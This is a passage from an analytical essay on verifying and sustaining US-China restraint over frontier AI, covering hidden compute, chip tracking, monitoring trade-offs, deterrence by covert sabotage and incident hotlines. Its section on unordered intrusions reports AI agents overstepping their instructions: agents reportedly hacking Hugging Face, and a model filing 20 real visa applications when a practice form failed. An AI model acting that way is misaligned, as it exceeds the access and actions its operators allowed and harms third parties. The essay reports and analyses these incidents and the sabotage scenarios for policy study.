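Some progress leaves few traces of either kind. A researcher may find a method that produces a better model from the same number of operations, and the discovery needs no new building. A state could then stay below a limit on computing and still reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Limits on the research itself are harder to check, since people can do much of it on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check such limits, including some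 aimed at secret projects.

A company can also keep a powerful model for its own use, and outsiders then learn much less about it than if the public could try it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could use such models to speed up its own research dramatically and keep the results secret, even without a government imposing secrecy. The post is explicitly speculative, and the company might find it hard to keep thousands of employees quiet. Still, a rival watching only for new data centres would see nothing unusual.

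Developers can also spread training over many sites. In the usual method, all the chips exchange updates constantly, so developers put them close together. In newer methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and the groups exchange updates only occasionally, so no single site needs to be large.

Spreading a run out makes each site harder to recognise but also creates more sites to find. Parshall considers 130 small installations hidden among 235,000 American premises that could house one. After n random inspections, the chance that inspectors have missed all 130 is about:

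(1 − 130/235,000)^n

In Parshall's model, 130 installations of 16 chips each can complete 10^26 operations in two years. The chance that inspectors miss all of them falls to 5 per cent after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 installations, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding at least one. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

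The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise an installation when they enter the building. If they missed half of them, they would need about twice as many visits. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can enter any business in the country. A government might arrange that for its own officials, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States letting the other's inspectors into thousands of private premises.

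### What cooperation could add

Rivals willing to cooperate could begin by declaring their large data centres and the number of chips in each. They could check these inventories against production records, because very few companies make the necessary parts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-speed memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

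This would work much better for new chips than for those already sold. If tracking had begun before anyone hid chips, the inventories should add up. Since it did not, inspectors would start with hundreds of thousands of chips missing from their records and could not tell from the total whether a government had hidden them or a reseller had lost the paperwork. That uncertainty should shrink as old chips wear out or become too slow to matter, provided no new ones go missing.

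Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. One per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice what the example uses. They also report the plan's argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. That argument is more reassuring to a state that fears losing a race than to one that fears a particular dangerous capability.

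To check what a declared site does, auditors need records that its owner can't alter later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre. Each device would compute a hash of that data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick a code and demand that the original data be sent to a secure facility that both sides trust. This is meant to make it infeasible for an owner to run undisclosed work and send the results out over those cables.

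The secure facility would then have to show that the work was permitted without revealing to the rival how the owner did it. According to Lawfare, cryptographers have developed ways to run an agreed program on private data and prove the result is correct while keeping the data secret. A developer might, for example, prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing the model or the training method. Inspectors could also repeat selected parts of a declared run and compare the results with the owner's records.

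Satellites, customs records, electricity meters, cameras, human inspectors, hashes and the basic cryptography all exist, but the system that would join them together at rival states' data centres does not. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that countries could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would require special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

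Cost may therefore be a smaller obstacle than trust, since the hardware has to withstand a government with the motive and resources to tamper with it. Even a perfect system would monitor only the sites connected to it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which proposes another way to check data centres without exposing their secrets, does not cover unknown sites and calls them "a very important, upstream problem".

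### Better monitoring, better spying

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep developing AI without facing a sudden surprise. Daley accepts that this would appeal only to governments that do not expect a short lead to become permanent, because a government that expected its lead to be decisive would not want to warn its rival.

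To check that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work. This is an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Daley adds that AI makes the trade-off worse. Software good enough to spot a prohibited run could also combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out a laboratory's plans. A government would have to worry about both today's software and any that its rival might later use on the stored records.

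A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement can then demand more proof, and the extra access would expose more secrets. Daley's central claim is that these problems make one another worse, so a better monitor can make an agreement less likely.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The canister scanner used under the INF missile treaty was a simple version of this. For AI, Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says the idea that such methods could work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

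Daley also wants experts from both sides to test suspected weaknesses under conditions agreed beforehand, so that opponents could not treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that monitoring is useless. An international group of seismologists set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, many of which later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty. An AI version would have to work much faster. Finally, monitors would need to check training runs in progress and be able to challenge them quickly, because once a developer has trained and copied a model, detection comes too late to serve as a warning.

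These remedies deal fairly well with information shared through agreed channels. They cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining it with what they learn elsewhere, and Daley says they would slow the cycle rather than break it. They also do little about undeclared sites, since a state that is hiding chips will not connect them to the monitoring system. Both governments could still use joint tests to learn how large a site their current methods are likely to miss.

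Daley's mechanism is plausible, but Daley does not show that it has already prevented an agreement. The INF scanner suggests that a better instrument can also help rivals agree when the question is as narrow as which of two missiles is in a canister. How much a government would lose through monitoring also depends on what is already public. Epoch publishes the location and estimated capacity of many of the largest data centres, so declaring those would reveal little. The more valuable secrets concern what the chips are doing, which satellites cannot show.

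## Covert sabotage of AI projects

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI, or suspects it of doing so in secret, may decide to sabotage the rival's project. Forbearance over AI can therefore mean not racing for a decisive lead, or not sabotaging a rival's chips, data or models. The United States and China could race openly while leaving each other's data centres alone, or both could slow down because each expected sabotage if it raced.

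### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had superintelligence, it might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger every state.

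*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the most likely route to a sudden lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take one year. They argue that no rival would wait for that to happen, so any state that raced for such a lead should expect others to disable its project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already exists. Large data centres are hard to protect, and building them deep underground would take three to five times as long.

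The first two columns of this table follow their example escalation ladder. The last column is a rough judgement based on earlier cases of covert action.

| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | That something had gone wrong, if anything |
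| Open cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code | That somebody had attacked |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Usually who had attacked |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening other assets | Usually who had attacked |

Under MAIM, a state refrains from sabotaging its rival's projects only while it believes that none of them is a bid for dominance. This limit is much less clear than "no sabotage" because it depends on a judgement about the rival's research. The state must also prepare for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they need not use missiles. Preparing such an attack means spying on the rival's systems and perhaps keeping a way into them, and a rival that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell whether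 its purpose is spying or sabotage.

To keep data centres vulnerable to sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest formal understandings against fortifying them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the ABM Treaty of 1972. They hope that fear of sabotage would lead states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. If inspections worked, states could leave ordinary commercial data centres alone.

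### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training with the Stuxnet worm's attack on the Natanz plant, where centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The centrifuges' control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers probably relied on infected USB drives or contractors' computers. One version of the worm spun the centrifuges too fast for fifteen minutes, waited about four weeks and then slowed them almost to a stop. An earlier version closed valves to raise the pressure in the machines while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

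Iranian centrifuges often broke down even without sabotage, and Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of them each year. Between late 2009 and early 2010 it replaced about 1,000 out of nearly 9,000, which was a lot for a few months, but the Iranians still blamed their own parts and staff. UN inspectors could count the machines leaving the plant but had no right to ask why. An early version of the Stuxnet worm was circulating by November 2007, but a Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet only in June 2010, after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. The sabotage may therefore have passed for ordinary failure for more than two years.

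Because Iran did not know that anyone was attacking Natanz, the attack gave it no reason to stop enriching uranium. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing. American officials reportedly estimated that the operation had set Iran back eighteen months to two years, but other experts doubted the delay was that long.

After Stuxnet was discovered, researchers published analyses of the worm, and Microsoft fixed the four previously unknown Windows flaws it had used. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built it. Iran meanwhile expanded its own hacking forces. American officials blamed Iran for malware that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and for attacks that made American banks' websites unreachable. A leaked NSA document from 2013 described the attacks on the banks as retaliation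 for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. If that is right, Stuxnet did lead to retaliation, but after a long delay and against different targets.

Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program without settling the dispute over it, and in June 2025 Israel bombed Natanz openly. Stuxnet is also only one case, and we know about it because the concealment failed. Other sabotage may have done more damage and still be mistaken for bad luck.

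### When a training run goes wrong

A large training run offers a saboteur similar cover, because thousands of chips work together for weeks or months and some of them always break. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If such failures were independent, the total would typically vary by about 20 through chance alone, so sabotage that caused 20 more interruptions would be hard to tell from bad luck. If sabotage caused 80 more, the developer would probably notice the increase but would still have to rule out a faulty batch of chips.

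A saboteur might instead let the run finish and make the resulting model slightly worse. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training involves randomness and that its results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong. The developer also has no identical, untouched run to compare the model with. But developers forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones and save copies of the model along the way, so a large shortfall would prompt an investigation, and the developer could restart from an earlier copy. Sabotage small enough to look like chance may only delay the project.

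An accident can also look like sabotage. If both governments expect attacks, a developer whose training run fails may suspect the rival. The rival does not know that anything has failed, so it sees any retaliation as unprovoked, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of private misperception.

### Threatening to use a secret

To deter a rival from racing, a state must convince it that sabotage would probably work. But if the state demonstrates how it would break in, the rival can fix the weakness, as Microsoft did when it patched the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had exploited. Weapons tests do not have this drawback. China's anti-satellite missiles worked just as well after other states had seen one destroy a satellite in 2007. A state that keeps its sabotage method secret preserves the capability, but its rival then cannot tell the threat from a bluff.

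A state that has several independent ways into a rival's systems can use one and let the rival wonder about the rest. A state can also rely on its reputation for hacking, as the United States has been able to do since Stuxnet. But the rival cannot tell from that reputation how likely an attack is to succeed next year, after it has replaced its software and searched its networks. A third option is to threaten an attack that does not depend on secrecy, such as a missile strike, but this carries a much greater risk of war.

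Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack. They also see an advantage in attacks that leave "few overt signs of intrusion", because these would cause little diplomatic trouble. A government can announce a general policy and still carry out individual attacks in secret. But a victim that mistakes an attack for an accident won't know it is being warned to stop.

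### Can rivals see enough?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the United States and China cannot follow each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be safe. Chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count but can be poor indicators of progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data matter too. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had developed at much lower cost than leading American ones. Washington might also overestimate China's progress, for example by seeing it stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service and sabotaging the project as a bid for superintelligence.

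Speed makes the problem worse because a breakthrough might come before foreign intelligence agencies understood what had happened, so a frightened government might attack early. The work is also spread across many laboratories, some with several sites, and Chinese ones are probably harder to penetrate than American ones. Closer spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often also steal its research. Each government would then have reason to increase secrecy, and perhaps to spread false reports that its research was going badly.

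A simple calculation shows why a government might act on weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sabotage would do the attacker 1 unit of harm through damaged relations and possible retaliation, has a 70 per cent chance of working, and would avert a loss of 20 units if the rival is bidding for dominance. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a bid exceeds 1/(0.7 × 20), or about 7 per cent. If deniability halved the harm to the attacker, the threshold would fall to under 4 per cent. The more a government fears its rival's success, and the easier sabotage is to deny, the less evidence it will require.

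Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim knows who launched it, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A rival that loses a data centre can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also lack credibility because the victim could threaten to respond. Under the American nuclear policy of 2018, for example, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They also doubt that a lead in AI would necessarily be decisive, since a rival could steal the leading model or keep its nuclear forces safe from attack.

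Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that even a credible threat might not deter. A state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the earlier example of breakout, a failed attempt led to permanent rivalry, and a state held back only if its chance of success was below 47 per cent. If a race would succeed 80 per cent of the time without interference, sabotage has to stop at least 42 per cent of attempts to deter it. A rival could just manage this by noticing six attempts in ten and stopping seven in ten of those. But if a state loses only one year's earnings when an attempt fails, after which both sides return to restraint, sabotage has to stop 86 per cent of attempts. Secret sabotage with no further punishment is therefore a weak deterrent unless it nearly always works.

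Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to a plan to destroy a whole industry, but a weaker one to a cyberattack on one leading project, which is what MAIM mainly requires. Mazarr's other objection is harder to answer. Without a clear threshold for an attack, each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the risk of a mistake would be high.

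Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. This promise to refrain from sabotage would not depend on any judgement about racing. Mazarr thinks the promise is feasible because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small and uneven advances, so no single moment will give either country complete power. Each country would keep investing in AI and make its own systems harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI systems more resilient.

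A government could break the promise with sabotage that looked like a technical fault, and the victim might never know. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would protect them but make it harder for a rival to see that nobody was racing. This loss of visibility is acceptable if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, but it could make both governments more afraid if a short lead can suddenly become decisive.

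### The reply to the critics

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that their critics had wrongly judged MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM would instead stop a dangerous project before it succeeded, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A developer that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, regardless of who carries it out.

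This answers the objection for racing, but restraint from sabotage still depends on attribution. If a state cannot tell who attacked its harmless project, it cannot punish the attacker, and others can attack such projects with little risk. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves mention that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might take drastic action against a country that is ahead. If Russia secretly ruined an American training run, Washington might blame China, the kind of misattribution that Baliga and colleagues modelled.

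Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to premature attacks, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections, agreed steps of escalation and talks about what each state finds intolerable. They may be right that governments would prepare sabotage anyway. But these measures require cooperation, while governments can threaten sabotage immediately. If they do so years before inspections begin, they will have to rely on intelligence that both sides of the debate agree is poor.

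They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an exact threshold, but the comparison is less helpful on whether rivals could tell that a threshold had been crossed. Everyone would notice if an American power grid went down, whereas an intelligence recursion could take place inside a known data centre with no visible change outside.

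Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion, in which AI takes over AI research from people, as a limit. They say that by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. How much time they had would depend on how soon they noticed. Companies may also hand research over to AI gradually, and a foreign government would have to judge how little human involvement put a project over the limit.

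RAND objects that some states would race anyway. Supporters of the sabotage threat reply that it would still be useful, because a racing state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. They add that the state's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and that, if all else failed, it would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. A state could learn this from an open attack, but only if it recognised the attack as a response to its AI project. The reply therefore supports an openly declared policy better than it supports the covert attacks at the bottom of the escalation ladder, and it does not show how to keep false alarms rare.

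### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Since these exchanges, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have broken into outside systems without orders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines one such incident, in which OpenAI's agents worked together over several days to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

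Less dramatic cases can also involve governments. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and the department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

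A laboratory that traces an intrusion to a rival country must now consider that the rival's government may have ordered it, that an AI agent may have strayed beyond its instructions, or that the government ordered it and is blaming an agent. Even tracing the intrusion to a particular data centre with certainty would not show which explanation is true. If stray agents caused as many of these intrusions as government hackers did, the chance that any one of them was deliberate would be one in two without other evidence. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking posed a similar problem, because an accuser had to show that a government had knowingly supported the theft.

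An innocent government could try to clear itself by opening the agent's records. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises to independently assess what its agents had done. Beijing and Washington are unlikely to give each other's investigators that kind of access to a leading laboratory, since the records could reveal how the laboratory trains its models and protects its network.

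Even a false excuse may sometimes be useful, because a victim that wants to avoid a confrontation can accept it, much as Washington kept quiet about Soviet pilots over Korea. But if governments routinely accept the excuse, they make deliberate intrusions safer. Governments could reduce this problem by holding a state responsible for serious damage done by agents on its territory, whether or not anyone ordered it. This would give the state more reason to make its companies control their agents, though a victim might punish a government for an accident.

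### What the US–China channel could settle

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). After President Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, both governments announced a communication channel for such incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), have almost the same wording, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

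Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A stray agent in a government network might count, but perhaps not one in a private laboratory. The announcements also leave open whether a government should report a failed training run that it only suspects was sabotaged.

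The channel could help most with a real accident that both governments want to contain. One government could report that an agent had escaped, give the other technical details to help find it, and say when it had shut the agent down. The harmed government could describe what it had seen before deciding whether to retaliate. This would make a private misperception visible to both sides, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model that is enough for two states that want peace to recover from it.

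A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has found anything. A government that had ordered a secret intrusion would usually prefer to say nothing, so an early warning is some evidence that the intrusion was accidental. However, a government could also confess to a minor accident to explain away the traces of a larger operation.

Early warning also requires companies to tell their own governments quickly, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent it does not know about. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

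China's record with earlier hotlines gives reason for caution. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the United States called and nobody answered. Fortune (2023) reports that military officials spoke about 24 hours later. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says Beijing also left hotline calls unanswered after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after military aircraft collided in 2001. One existing military line requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and an agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. War on the Rocks notes that Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War.

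In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled partly on existing US–China talks about military safety at sea. Experts could use these meetings to agree on definitions, decide which records a company should preserve after an incident, and settle who must answer a call and how soon.

Even a perfectly working channel between Beijing and Washington would carry only what each government chose to say. It could not show whether an agent had acted on orders, and it would give neither side a right to inspect the other's records. It would do little against successful covert sabotage, because a developer that blames its own chips for a failed run has no reason to ask its government to contact the other. A developer that suspects sabotage may also keep quiet, because a report would reveal the extent of the damage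 and the investigators' findings to the possible attacker.

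## Is restraint over AI inherently less stable?

An incident channel carries only what Washington and Beijing choose to tell each other, so neither can use it to confirm that the other is holding back. Rivals had better evidence about nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and about destroyed satellites. The argument that restraint over AI will therefore be less stable has five premises:

1. Rivals hold back only if each can see the other's breaches and tell who committed them.
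2. Breaches are harder to see in AI than in nuclear or anti-satellite testing.
3. A state can sabotage a rival's AI project and deny it.
4. The gain from a breach may be decisive, and it is growing quickly.
5. These difficulties come from the technology itself, so better arrangements could not remove them.

Without the fifth premise, the argument would show only that restraint is fragile at present.

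### Six acts

"Restraint over AI" can mean holding back from at least six acts, and the premises fit some better than others. The table compares these acts with three kinds of weapons test. The entries are rough judgements about two rival states that do not inspect each other.

| Act | Would a rival detect it? | Could it tell who was responsible? | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the atmosphere | Almost certainly, and at once | Yes | Small for a state that has tested often, larger for others |
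| Small underground nuclear test | Often not, below about 500 tonnes | Yes, at a known test site | Usually modest |
| Destroying a satellite with a missile | Yes, within days | Yes | Large before a first success, small afterwards |
| Very large training run | It would see the building but not the run | Yes | Large, possibly decisive |
| Small-scale AI research | Rarely | Yes, if it found the research | Usually small, occasionally very large |
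| Internal use of a strong model | Rarely, and perhaps months late | Yes | Large if the model speeds up research |
| Release of a strong model | Yes, at once | Yes | Moderate, because release also shows rivals what the model can do |
| Theft of a model's weights | Sometimes, often late | Often the country, seldom who gave the order | Large for a state that is behind |
| Sabotage of a project | Often not, if it resembles a technical fault | With difficulty | Grows as the rival nears a decisive lead |

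A government that discovers a forbidden training run will usually know whose it is, because it has found the run in somebody's data centre. Attribution is a serious problem only for theft and sabotage, and a single act of either is unlikely to decide a race, because theft mostly helps the thief catch up and sabotage mostly causes delay. Internal use of a strong model could produce a decisive lead, but if that use were discovered, it would be clear who was responsible.

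No single act therefore fits every premise, and the argument looks stronger than it is when it combines the deniability of sabotage with the stakes of a race, which are features of different acts. Still, doubt about one kind of restraint can end another. A state that suspects its rival of secretly using a powerful model has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres.

Restraint on releasing models is the most promising of the six. A rival would notice a breach sooner than it would notice a small underground nuclear test. But a developer that keeps a model off the market can still use it for its own research, which may be more dangerous than releasing it.

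### Must rivals see each other's breaches?

As worded, the first premise is too strong. In the earlier formula, restraint could survive even if eight out of nine breaches went unnoticed, as long as the temptation was small. American restraint over germ weapons outlasted a Soviet breach that Washington knew little about. Detection is also not enough by itself to preserve restraint, since Khrushchev and the Chinese armed forces both went ahead with tests they knew the world would see.

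A better version of the argument is that detection has to improve as the temptation to cheat grows. This version is defensible, but it depends heavily on how much a state could gain from a breach. American officials had never placed much value on germ weapons, while few governments see so little value in AI.

### How much can a developer hide?

AI developers have a commercial reason to reveal what their models can do. A company earns nothing from a model it keeps secret, and once it sells access, its rivals can test the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the gaps are that small, hidden work has not yet put any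 developer far ahead.

Short delays in discovery could matter much more, however, if AI speeds up research. Suppose a secret model makes a developer's research k times as fast, and a rival notices after t years. By then the developer has gained (k − 1)t years of extra progress. If research runs at twice the normal speed, a six-month delay gives the developer half a year of extra progress. At ten times the normal speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, the same delay gives it four and a half years.

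Anthropic has provided the best evidence of how much an outsider can learn about such a speed-up. It let METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study the company's research from August to October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent eleven weeks on data about model performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and learned when most employees first got access to them. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

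METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could report that a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted. The transparency–security trade-off therefore arose even between a company and an evaluator it had invited in.

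Anthropic itself was unsure how fast it was progressing. Its public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

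A foreign intelligence agency might steal the evidence Anthropic redacted, but METR had already seen it and still would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3x or 3x. The second premise is therefore strong for internal research, as long as companies and governments deny each other access. But METR did find the acceleration within three months, so a visitor with good access can learn a great deal.

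### Does AI make sabotage more deniable?

States sabotaged one another deniably long before AI, and a victim can respond to some of this sabotage by keeping better records and spare copies. AI makes denial easier because training runs often fail by themselves and an AI agent may break into a foreign network without orders. A developer can reduce both problems by logging what its chips and agents do, but it can use those logs to persuade a rival only if the rival trusts them. Even so, Hendrycks and Khoja's exchange with their critics showed that deniability harms a promise not to sabotage more than a promise not to race.

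### How large is the gain?

Supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, usually treat the pace of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that this overestimates the benefits of racing and neglects the risks. It adds that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too.

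Whether a state gains from racing depends heavily on the risk of disaster. Suppose that winning a race is worth 6, mutual restraint 3 and a disaster 0. A state that is sure to win but causes a disaster with probability x expects 6(1 − x) from racing, which is more than 3 only if x is below one half. If both governments put the risk higher than that, neither wants to race alone, and they need reassurance more than deterrence.

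AI developers may disagree, though, about whether a system is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would do so. The superpowers had fewer other developers to worry about when they stopped nuclear testing in 1958, although France was already preparing its first bomb.

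A state's position in the race may also matter more than the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and varied the maximum private risk across three treatments. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Like the other laboratory games, this one involved individuals and modest stakes, but its result fits the German decision of January 1917, when leaders who expected a slow defeat took a gamble.

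Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive, but the fourth premise does not require it to be, because governments act on what they believe. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but it also describes countries as having a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Amodei wants to slow down but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If officials share these views, the temptation is large even if the views are wrong.

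### Technology or present arrangements?

Some of the difficulty of sustaining restraint over AI comes from choices people could change. Manufacturers sold most of today's AI chips without tracking them to their final users. Companies decide which evaluators to admit and what the public may read. No agreement between the United States and China defines a prohibited training run.

Other difficulties would remain under almost any arrangement. The same chips can run a model for customers or train a forbidden one. Anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can copy them.

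Past experts were sometimes wrong about which difficulties would last. In 1959, Latter's proposal to muffle underground tests by setting them off in large cavities seemed to make them almost impossible to police, but the largest measured reduction in seismic signal is about a quarter of what he predicted. A year after CORONA satellites began returning photographs, the supposed missile gap had been disproved. Inspectors may likewise find new ways to monitor AI. But explosions and missile silos gave engineers physical signals to detect, whereas a researcher who discovers a better training method may produce no signal outside one office.

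The fifth premise is therefore most convincing for small-scale research and least convincing for very large training runs, which need power, buildings and scarce chips. Internal use of a strong model lies in between, because inspectors could observe it if governments let them in. Efficiency gains will gradually turn some large runs into small ones, so a limit that inspectors can enforce this year may become unenforceable unless the two governments keep lowering it.

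### When better information makes a race worse

Detecting a breach helps to sustain restraint, but models of races towards a dangerous technology suggest that it is not always better for rivals to know more about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner receives 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

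Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and expect about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader is secure only if overtaking does not pay:

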